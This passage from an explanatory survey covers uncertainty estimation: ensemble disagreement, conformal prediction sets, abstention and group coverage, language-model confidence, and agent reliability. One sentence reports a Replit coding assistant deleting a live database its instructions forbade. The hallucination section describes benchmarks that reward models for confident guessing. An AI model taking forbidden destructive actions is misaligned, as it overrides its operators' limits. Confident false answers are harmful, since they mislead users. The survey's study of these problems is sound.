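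A shortcut can also increase disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, and coloured each image according to its group. They showed the networks uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the groups. Each network was almost fully confident, but they chose different groups. Networks trained without the colour shortcut disagreed much less on the zeros, though the zeros were just as new to them. When the shortcut was subtler, a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Disagreement therefore depended on what the networks had learned as well as on how unfamiliar the image was.

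Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that ensemble members disagree less as networks grow, and suggests that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Two averages of 100 opinions differ less than two single opinions do, even if all 200 people share a misconception. Vieira and colleagues found a similar drop in disagreement in networks for linked data. Ensembling raised the probability of the correct label by less than 1% in their classification tasks, compared with about 20% in well-known image studies.

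Ensemble members adapted from the same pretrained model are likely to share more mistakes than members trained from scratch. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* that networks whose weights ended up in the same low-loss region repeated each other's mistakes more often than networks from different regions. They cite earlier work in which two networks that started from the same pretrained weights ended up in the same region. Adapting one pretrained model five times takes much less computation than training five models from scratch, but the resulting members may disagree less.

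Models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one large leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance. This held for every pair, and more accurate models tended to agree more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models in the vote account for some of the gap, but a user who took a large majority as proof would often have been misled.

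Disagreement among networks can also look more useful than it is, because it can reveal most errors while missing important ones that the networks share. Suppose an ensemble makes 100 errors on a set of chest X-rays. In 80 of them, the networks went wrong for unrelated reasons, and they disagree on 72 of those. The other 20 are untreated collapsed lungs that every network missed because the X-rays showed no chest drain. A radiologist who checks every X-ray on which the networks disagree will catch 72% of the errors but none of the untreated collapsed lungs.

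## Prediction sets and declining to answer

The uncertainty estimates in the previous section come with no guarantee. A radiologist who reviews the X-rays on which networks disagree doesn't know how many errors remain in the others. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by turning any model's scores into a set of possible answers, such as "pneumonia or tuberculosis". Engineers choose in advance how often the set will contain the correct answer, which is called the coverage. Alternatively, they can have the model decline to answer when it is uncertain and pass the case to a person.

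### From scores to sets

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. Suppose engineers want 90% coverage and have 999 labelled cases held out from training.

1. Run the model on these calibration cases. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong.
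2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ cases and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For each new case, calculate what the score would be if each class were the correct one. Put every class with a score at or below the threshold into the set.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. An X-ray with 70% for pneumonia, 20% for tuberculosis and 10% for cancer gets a set containing pneumonia and tuberculosis, while one with 96% for pneumonia gets a set containing only pneumonia. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the size of the error, and the set is then an interval extending by the threshold on either side of the prediction.

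If $C(X)$ is the set for a new case $X$ with correct answer $Y$, the theorem states that

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof starts by ranking the new case's score, calculated with its correct class, among the 999 calibration scores. If the new case is like the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions. The set contains the correct class if the score is in one of the first 900 positions, which has a 900/1,000, or 90%, chance of happening.

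This argument requires only that the new case and the calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It holds for any model, even one whose probabilities are inaccurate. Independent random draws from one source are exchangeable, but X-rays from a new scanner generally aren't exchangeable with calibration X-rays from a different one.

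A poor model needs larger prediction sets to reach the same coverage. If its scores for ten classes were random noise, the sets would need to contain nine classes on average to reach 90% coverage, so they would be valid but too large to be useful.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. Any particular sample of 999 cases gives a threshold slightly too high or too low, so the true coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, that range is about three times as wide.

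A prediction set can include the correct diagnosis even when the model's first choice is wrong. In four cancer-classification tasks in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the sets contained the correct label for 79.7% of the samples that the models misclassified. This figure depends on the models' accuracy as well as on the method. If every set includes the model's first choice and 90% of sets contain the correct label, the sets will include the correct label for half of the errors made by a model with 80% accuracy, and for 80% of the errors made by a model with 50% accuracy. A high figure can therefore mean that the model's first choice is often wrong.

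### Coverage on the cases that matter

Coverage is an average over cases, like accuracy and calibration. Suppose 95% of a hospital's cases are routine and the sets contain the correct answer for 92% of them, but for only 52% of the other 5%, which are the cases that matter. Overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 52\% = 90\%$$

The guarantee holds exactly, but in 1,000 of the important cases, 480 sets would omit the correct diagnosis. A doctor who relied on the guarantee would expect only 100 to omit it.

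A group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the cases can have coverage as low as $1 - \alpha/\pi$. With a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), a group that makes up half the cases must have at least 80% coverage, but a group that makes up a tenth or less can have none.

The choice of score affects how evenly misses are spread across groups. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much. An alternative score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. This generally spreads coverage more evenly but does not guarantee coverage for any particular group.

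Coverage also doesn't control what somebody does with a set. A melanoma patient may still be sent home when the set is "melanoma or harmless mole", even though it contains the right answer. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) measured how often severe cases led to a harmful action under policies that choose both a set and an action. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, a policy designed to limit overall loss took no action on 4.68% of severe cases. Adding a penalty for harmful actions cut this to 0.54% but raised the average loss from 0.39 to 1.18 on a scale that experts had set.

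Proving that a policy is safe for a rare group takes more cases than most datasets have. Li and Yu's skin-lesion data included 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, and the policy made no harmful errors on them. By the formula for clean tests given earlier, 42 cases without a harmful error can only show that the rate of such errors is below about 7%. Because Li and Yu tested many policies and groups at once, they used a more cautious upper bound of 21.6% and declined to certify that the rate was below 5%.

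### Separate thresholds for known groups

If engineers know which group each case belongs to, they can run the procedure separately for each group, giving each its own threshold and 90% guarantee. They can also set a threshold for each class, which guarantees coverage among patients who have a particular disease, even though nobody knows in advance who they are. Neither version can guarantee coverage for a hidden subclass, because the calibration cases aren't labeled by subclass.

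Small groups make the thresholds unreliable. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases per group, and a 95% target needs at least 19. With fewer, no observed score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and only a set containing every answer is guaranteed to meet the target. If engineers use the largest observed score anyway, coverage is $n/(n+1)$, so four calibration cases give 80%.

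In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) found that separate thresholds can backfire even above these minimums. They predicted how 4,591 Americans would rate AI's expected impact on a five-point scale, and repeated the analysis with 100 random splits of the data. With one threshold, coverage was 90.5% overall, but average coverage across 12 groups defined by race and education ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian or other" category with some college education.

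With a single threshold, coverage in the best-covered and worst-covered groups within each split differed by 13.5 points on average. Separate thresholds increased this gap to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger. The smallest group had only 32 calibration cases, so its threshold depended heavily on which people happened to be in the sample. Chance probably accounts for much of the gap under both methods, because small test groups also give noisy coverage figures. Moving each group's threshold part of the way toward the common one reduced the gap to 13.3 points, about the same as with a single threshold.

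### Coverage by group in Alzheimer's forecasts

Separate thresholds had a larger effect in Zhong, Wang and colleagues' *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026). The paper uses data from a patient's first visit to forecast brain and memory measurements one to four years later, and counts a forecast as covered only if every measurement at a visit falls inside its interval. The table shows coverage for some groups in a 400-person study of Alzheimer's disease, with a 90% target.

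| Group | Test visits | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| More severe symptoms | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

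The two standard methods failed for different reasons. With one threshold, the intervals were too narrow for patients whose outcomes were harder to predict, and more data would not have widened them. Separate thresholds for each group could have corrected this, but each calibration sample had only about 73 people, so a rare group might have had only a few.

The combined method pools calibration scores from several rounds of training, sets a threshold for each group, and keeps every interval at least as wide as the common one. Its coverage was at least 90% in every row of the table. For patients with more severe symptoms, the intervals were about twice as wide as with a common threshold, which may accurately reflect how little the model can predict for them.

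With 40 visits, a result of 82.5% is compatible with true coverage of 90%. Averaging across groups gives stronger evidence of low coverage. In this study and a second one with 658 people, coverage with a single threshold averaged 6.1 points below target for groups at high genetic or clinical risk (confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average for demographic groups was on target, partly because high and low results cancelled out. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) found low coverage for Black and Asian participants in forecasts of brain volume. Separate thresholds restored coverage by widening these participants' intervals.

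### Why no method can cover every patient equally

A patient would like a guarantee that applies to people exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

Earlier proofs had shown that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration data will almost never contain a patient with exactly the same measurements as the new one, and outcomes for those exact measurements could be unlike outcomes for any others. To guarantee coverage despite this, a method has to give intervals whose expected length is infinite.

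Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to guarantee this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell on one group containing 5% of patients, that group's miss rate would be 0.5/5, or 10%. The intervals would be extremely wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The solution is to guarantee coverage only for a limited collection of groups, such as patients with similar measurements. Multicalibration has to limit its list of groups for much the same reason.

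### Reweighting when the cases change

Engineers can restore the guarantee under a covariate shift by weighting the calibration scores, much as they reweight test results to estimate accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half of its calibration data come from infants and half from adults, but 95% of the patients in use are adults.

Suppose the original threshold covers 98% of infants and 82% of adults, which gives 90% coverage on the calibration mix but only 82.8% in use. The engineers therefore weight each adult's score by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each infant's by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. They then raise the threshold until the scores below it carry 90% of the total weight, which includes a weight for the new case.

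This weighting restores 90% coverage on average over the new mix, though adults may still have lower coverage than infants. It requires the correct weights, which are hard to obtain for images. For gradual drift, engineers can give recent cases more weight. Coverage can then fall below the target by at most twice the weighted average difference between the old cases' distributions and the new case's distribution, but engineers rarely know how large that difference is.

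### When a model declines to answer

A prediction set of six diseases may be valid, but a doctor can do little with it. Many systems give only one answer, however uncertain that answer is. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software always provides an answer, even when doctors would remain uncertain.

A model that can abstain usually answers only if its confidence is at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, the share of cases that the model answers, and should also lower the error rate among those answers. Plotting the error rate against the answer rate shows the tradeoff between them as the threshold changes. The 1,000 answers used earlier to explain calibration error give three points on such a curve.

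| Confidence threshold | Answer rate | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.4% |
| 70% | 80% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 10.0% |

That model was poorly calibrated, yet abstention halved its error rate. The curve depends on discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 79.6% would be perfectly calibrated, but abstention could not help it, because any threshold would accept either every answer or none. A correction that changes the confidence values but keeps the cases in the same order does not change the curve. Calibration still matters for choosing a threshold without labelled data. If confidence is calibrated, answers at or above 90% confidence will be wrong at most 10% of the time on average.

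### Abstention can make the worst group worse

The error curve is also an average over cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text where networks were known to use shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the networks answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy did not always benefit.

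On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the threshold rose. On three other datasets, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It rose steadily only on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the network answered half of the MultiNLI cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

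A shortcut can cause this by making a network confidently wrong. Suppose a network classifies 900 routine X-rays and 100 X-rays of untreated patients.

| | Right, answering everything | Right, after abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 855 of 900 (95%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |
| Untreated | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| All | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) | 799 of 860 (92.9%) |

The network declined 40 untreated cases, but it would have been right on 25 of them. No doctor will check the 45 errors that remain. One of the five datasets closely resembles this example. Its task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and networks tend to miss the fluid in patients who have no chest tube or other device.

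Jones and colleagues also compared each network with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but chose which cases to decline without regard to group. The real networks did substantially worse on the worst-performing group, so declining to answer widened the gaps between groups. They found similar results when they measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout.

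An analysis by Jones and colleagues explains part of the pattern. It counts confidence as positive when an answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and assumes that these values follow a bell curve within each group. Abstention removes the values near zero, which leaves mostly right answers in a group whose curve is centred above zero and mostly wrong ones in a group whose curve is centred below it. A group with an accuracy below 50% therefore becomes less accurate on the questions the model still answers. Abstention improved every group when Jones and colleagues first used worst-group training to bring the groups' accuracies closer together, but that training needs group labels.

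### Thresholds with less to see

Abstention should also help when the input gets worse, provided that the model's confidence falls with its accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that accepts images and text. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave its confidence in each answer. It first received up to 18 still frames per video.

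| Confidence threshold | Answer rate | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The threshold worked well here, though the last row has only 52 answers, one of them wrong. Ortiz then gave the model six frames per video. At a threshold of 0.71, the answer rate fell to 53.7% and the error rate was 9.3%, almost the same as before.

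Ortiz nevertheless considers this a failure, because removing two thirds of the frames lowered the model's average confidence only from 0.83 to 0.80. But confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and six frames are probably enough to answer many questions. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by 3.8 points, close to the 2.8-point fall in confidence, so the threshold passed the test on this measure.

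A second experiment also supports Ortiz's conclusion. Ortiz asked the model for a single letter and used the probability it assigned to that letter as its confidence. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. Its overconfidence therefore grew from about 5 points to about 9. Neither experiment changed the input as severely as the heavy cloud that made the satellite-image models so overconfident, so a threshold that still works when frames are missing may fail under a larger shift.

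### What people do with sets and declined cases

Abstention improves a system only if somebody handles the declined cases better than the model would have. In the table of 1,000 answers, a threshold of 90% leaves 50 errors among the cases the model still answers and passes 500 cases to people. The model would have been right on 346 of those 500, or 69%. If people are right on 85% of them, total errors fall from 204 to 125. If people are right on 65%, total errors rise to 225, and the hospital has also paid for the extra work. A doctor's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on declined ones, because the cases that a model finds hard are often hard for people too.

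Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a randomised trial with 450 paid volunteers. People without help were less accurate on the cases where the model's sets were large. The tasks were to name an object shown for about a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in an online comment, and say what kind of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage.

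On all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people who saw three answers. On the emotion task, they averaged 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people who saw three answers. The conformal sets were smaller on average and also varied in size, so it is unclear from this trial how much of the benefit came from having fewer options and how much from knowing when the model was uncertain. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

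The model alone would have done better than people with its help on two of the three tasks. On one of those two, the emotion task, its first choice was right 67.2% of the time. On the third, the object task, people did better than the model even without help. The volunteers were not experts, so doctors might use prediction sets differently.

Equal coverage for every group does not ensure equal benefit. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues ran a second trial with 600 people, again assigning 50 to each combination of task and type of help. The three tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph, a person's occupation from a short biography, and the emotion in a recorded voice. Some volunteers saw sets made with a single threshold, and others saw sets with a separate threshold for each age group or gender.

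In the photograph task, a single threshold raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% when the person pictured was younger and by 8% when the person was older, compared with no help. Separate thresholds raised the odds by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. The drop was not statistically significant on its own, but separate thresholds made the benefits more unequal on all three tasks.

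The likely reason is that equal coverage requires larger sets for groups that the model classifies less accurately, and larger sets help people less. On the photographs, the largest difference in average set size between groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 classes. The researchers recommend equal set sizes instead. But the sets will then contain the correct answer less often for the groups that the model classifies less accurately, and users who have been told that coverage is 90% will trust those sets too much.

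Experiments on handing declined cases to people give weaker evidence. In a 2022 study described in the first trial's report, Babbar and colleagues compared single answers, conformal sets and a scheme that left some cases entirely to people. They hand-picked images to highlight cases where the model's first choice was wrong or the scheme made the sets smaller, so their results don't show how much the scheme would help on ordinary cases.

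*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to make a decision from a prediction set, because the set leaves out how likely each answer is. Users may still like seeing sets or intervals. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses consistently rated graphs with conformal intervals as clear, trustworthy and useful, but the survey did not measure their decisions. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that nobody has tested whether showing uncertainty changes the treatment that patients with chronic kidney disease receive.

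## Confidence and reliability in language models and agents

A prediction set needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a language model doesn't have. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different outputs with the same meaning, and a long answer can contain nine true claims and one false one. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

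Agents are even harder to assess. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to take a series of actions to complete a task. An early mistake can spoil every later step, and some actions, such as a payment to the wrong person, are irreversible. An agent may also take different steps each time it attempts the same task, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

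### Three sources of confidence

The oldest source is the model's token probabilities. Before writing each token $w_i$, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, using the same softmax formula as a classifier. The probability of a whole answer is the product:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to its answer takes no extra computation to obtain, but it measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a model gives 40%, 30% and 20% to three wordings of the same answer, each looks doubtful even though the answer has 90% in total. Long answers also get low probabilities because the token probabilities are multiplied, so twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%. Multiple-choice questions, as in Ortiz's video test, avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter.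 But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary users of the leading commercial models can't see the probabilities.

Engineers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how many answers have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. This works with any model, but it multiplies the computation and requires a way to judge whether two answers match. A model that has learned something false may also repeat it every time, just as the members of an ensemble can share a mistake.

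The easiest way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it for the percentage chance that it is right. This can be done even after a long series of actions, where no two runs are alike. But the model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of its output, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model is right.

Later training affects all three sources. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and the penalty is log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Developers then often train the model on human preferences, raising the probability of answers that people rate highly. After that, token probabilities partly reflect those preferences, not just how likely each token is in text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated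 on a multiple-choice exam before this stage and less so afterwards. Preference training is also likely to make repeated answers more alike, including wrong ones, and to raise stated percentages if raters prefer answers that sound sure. The size of these two effects probably varies a lot between models.

Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects the percentages that models give as their confidence. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion weights, on 30,000 mathematics problems. The larger model's accuracy on new problems rose from 75% to 83%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. On the GPQA science questions, the same model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 25 to 40 points.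 The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did nothing to keep the percentage informative. A reward that pushes a model toward one answer may also make its repeated answers agree more often, whether or not they are right, though Finlay and colleagues did not test this.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Finlay and colleagues argue that a confidence percentage given before the reasoning estimates how often the model solves the question, while one given afterwards estimates the chance that its particular answer is correct. CALIBER trains models to give both estimates.

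1. The model attempts each problem several times. In each attempt it gives a percentage, writes its working and its answer, and gives a second percentage.
2. A checking program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. Training compares the percentage from before the working with the share of all attempts that were right, and the percentage from after it with the mark for that one attempt.

The reward for an attempt is

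$$R = c + f + \big[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\bar{c})^2\big] + \big[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{c}$ is the share of attempts that were right, and $f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. If six of eight attempts succeed, the target before the working is 75% in all eight. The target afterwards is 100% in six of them and 0% in two. The squared terms reward honest percentages for the same reason that the Brier score does. Without the term $c$, a model could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

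The table compares CALIBER with three other kinds of training on new mathematics problems. For CALIBER it uses the percentage given after the answer.

| Training | ECE, 7 billion weights | AUROC | ECE, 30 billion weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.1 points | 0.50 | 16.2 points | 0.53 |
| One percentage, before the working | 7.0 | 0.68 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| One percentage, after the answer, with a mixed target | 5.9 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 0.81 |
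| CALIBER | 2.8 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.80 |

CALIBER lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points compared with training for correct answers only. When the larger model was trained to give a single percentage before its working, its percentages were well calibrated but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an ECE of 2.3 points and an AUROC of 0.51), much like a program that gives every patient the average risk.

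CALIBER's lead in the larger model is too small to mean much. Finlay and colleagues also used results on these same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so all the figures are probably a little too good. The tests on other subjects don't have this problem. On GPQA, CALIBER's ECE was 9.3 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, compared with 12.7 and 9.0 for the best method with one percentage. But the smaller model's AUROC was only 0.59, so its calibration carried over to new subjects better than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where both models got about 5% of the short factual questions right, the ECE was still 30 and 40 points.

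When the targets were swapped to check that the choice mattered, the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 2.5 to 14.3 points. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the wrong targets than with the right ones, so the benefit of matching targets showed mostly on unfamiliar questions.

### Why tests reward guessing

A model can have a usable estimate of its own accuracy and still answer when it should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations, which are plausible, confident statements that are false, on how developers train and test models. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), sets out the argument in two parts.

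Language models can hallucinate even if their pretraining text contains no false statements. Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that the text never mentions. But sentences about birthdays usually contain a date, so a model trained to continue text realistically will produce one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound uses facts that appear once because their number gives a good estimate of how much was never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

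The proof applies to a pretrained model whose probabilities are calibrated. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered.

The other part explains why later training has not solved the problem. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy even if $p$ is 1%. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model, so they tend to keep the ones that lead to the most guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher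 than GPT-5-mini, although it answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". Gu and colleagues' medical test also gave no credit for declining to answer.

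### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. Answering then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. If users want an answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$, the penalty should make $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$, so

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 9, an answer that has an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

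Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They also tested a simple agreement check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers match, and declines to answer if they don't. The results below are inferred from the published scores for questions that did not mention the scoring rule.

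| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per error, all four score higher with the check than without. When Kalai and colleagues put the rule into the questions, the check helped all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero, where they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

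Stating the penalty did not make the models decline enough questions. At both 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by declining every question. The check did not catch every error, and Gemini 3 Pro still answered 9% of the questions wrongly after it.

A few evaluations now count errors separately. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives a net score of right answers minus wrong ones. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record on it in April 2026 with 57% accuracy, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining,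 so GPT-5.5 was wrong on roughly 38% of all questions and declined about 5%. Its net score would be about 19 per 100 questions with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, and far below zero with a 9-point penalty. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and these figures may not apply to them.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Marking every reply as right, wrong or declined also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912, but check". A score that penalises wrong answers is still an average, so bad guesses about one rare disease would barely lower it.

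### What reliability means for an agent

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's reliability in four parts, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two imaginary agents that each succeed 90% of the time show why accuracy isn't enough. Agent A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task. If a company runs one task eight times, agent B has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of succeeding on all eight runs, while agent A will succeed on all of them or none, depending on the task.

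Consistency captures this difference. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

This measure of consistency is 1 when every run of a task ends the same way and 0 when half the runs succeed. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without accuracy. Agent A is also not the better choice for everybody. If its owner can recognise the tenth task, a person can do that task instead. Otherwise, the customers who need it will get a failure every time, like the patients in a hidden subclass. The full consistency score also includes whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and how much its cost varies.

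Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81% when somebody rewords its instructions scores 0.9.

Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. Agent B would score 0.91 by stating 90% confidence after every task, even though this would not distinguish its successes from its failures, so Rabanser and colleagues also report calibration and discrimination separately.

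Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the worst breach is. The overall score averages the other three parts and excludes safety, because an average would hide rare disasters. For example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests to an airline. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers found errors in 24 of them.

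The team ran each agent on every task five times under the same conditions, turning off the randomness in its word choice where the model allowed it. They also ran five rewordings of each task, changed details such as date formats and field names, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

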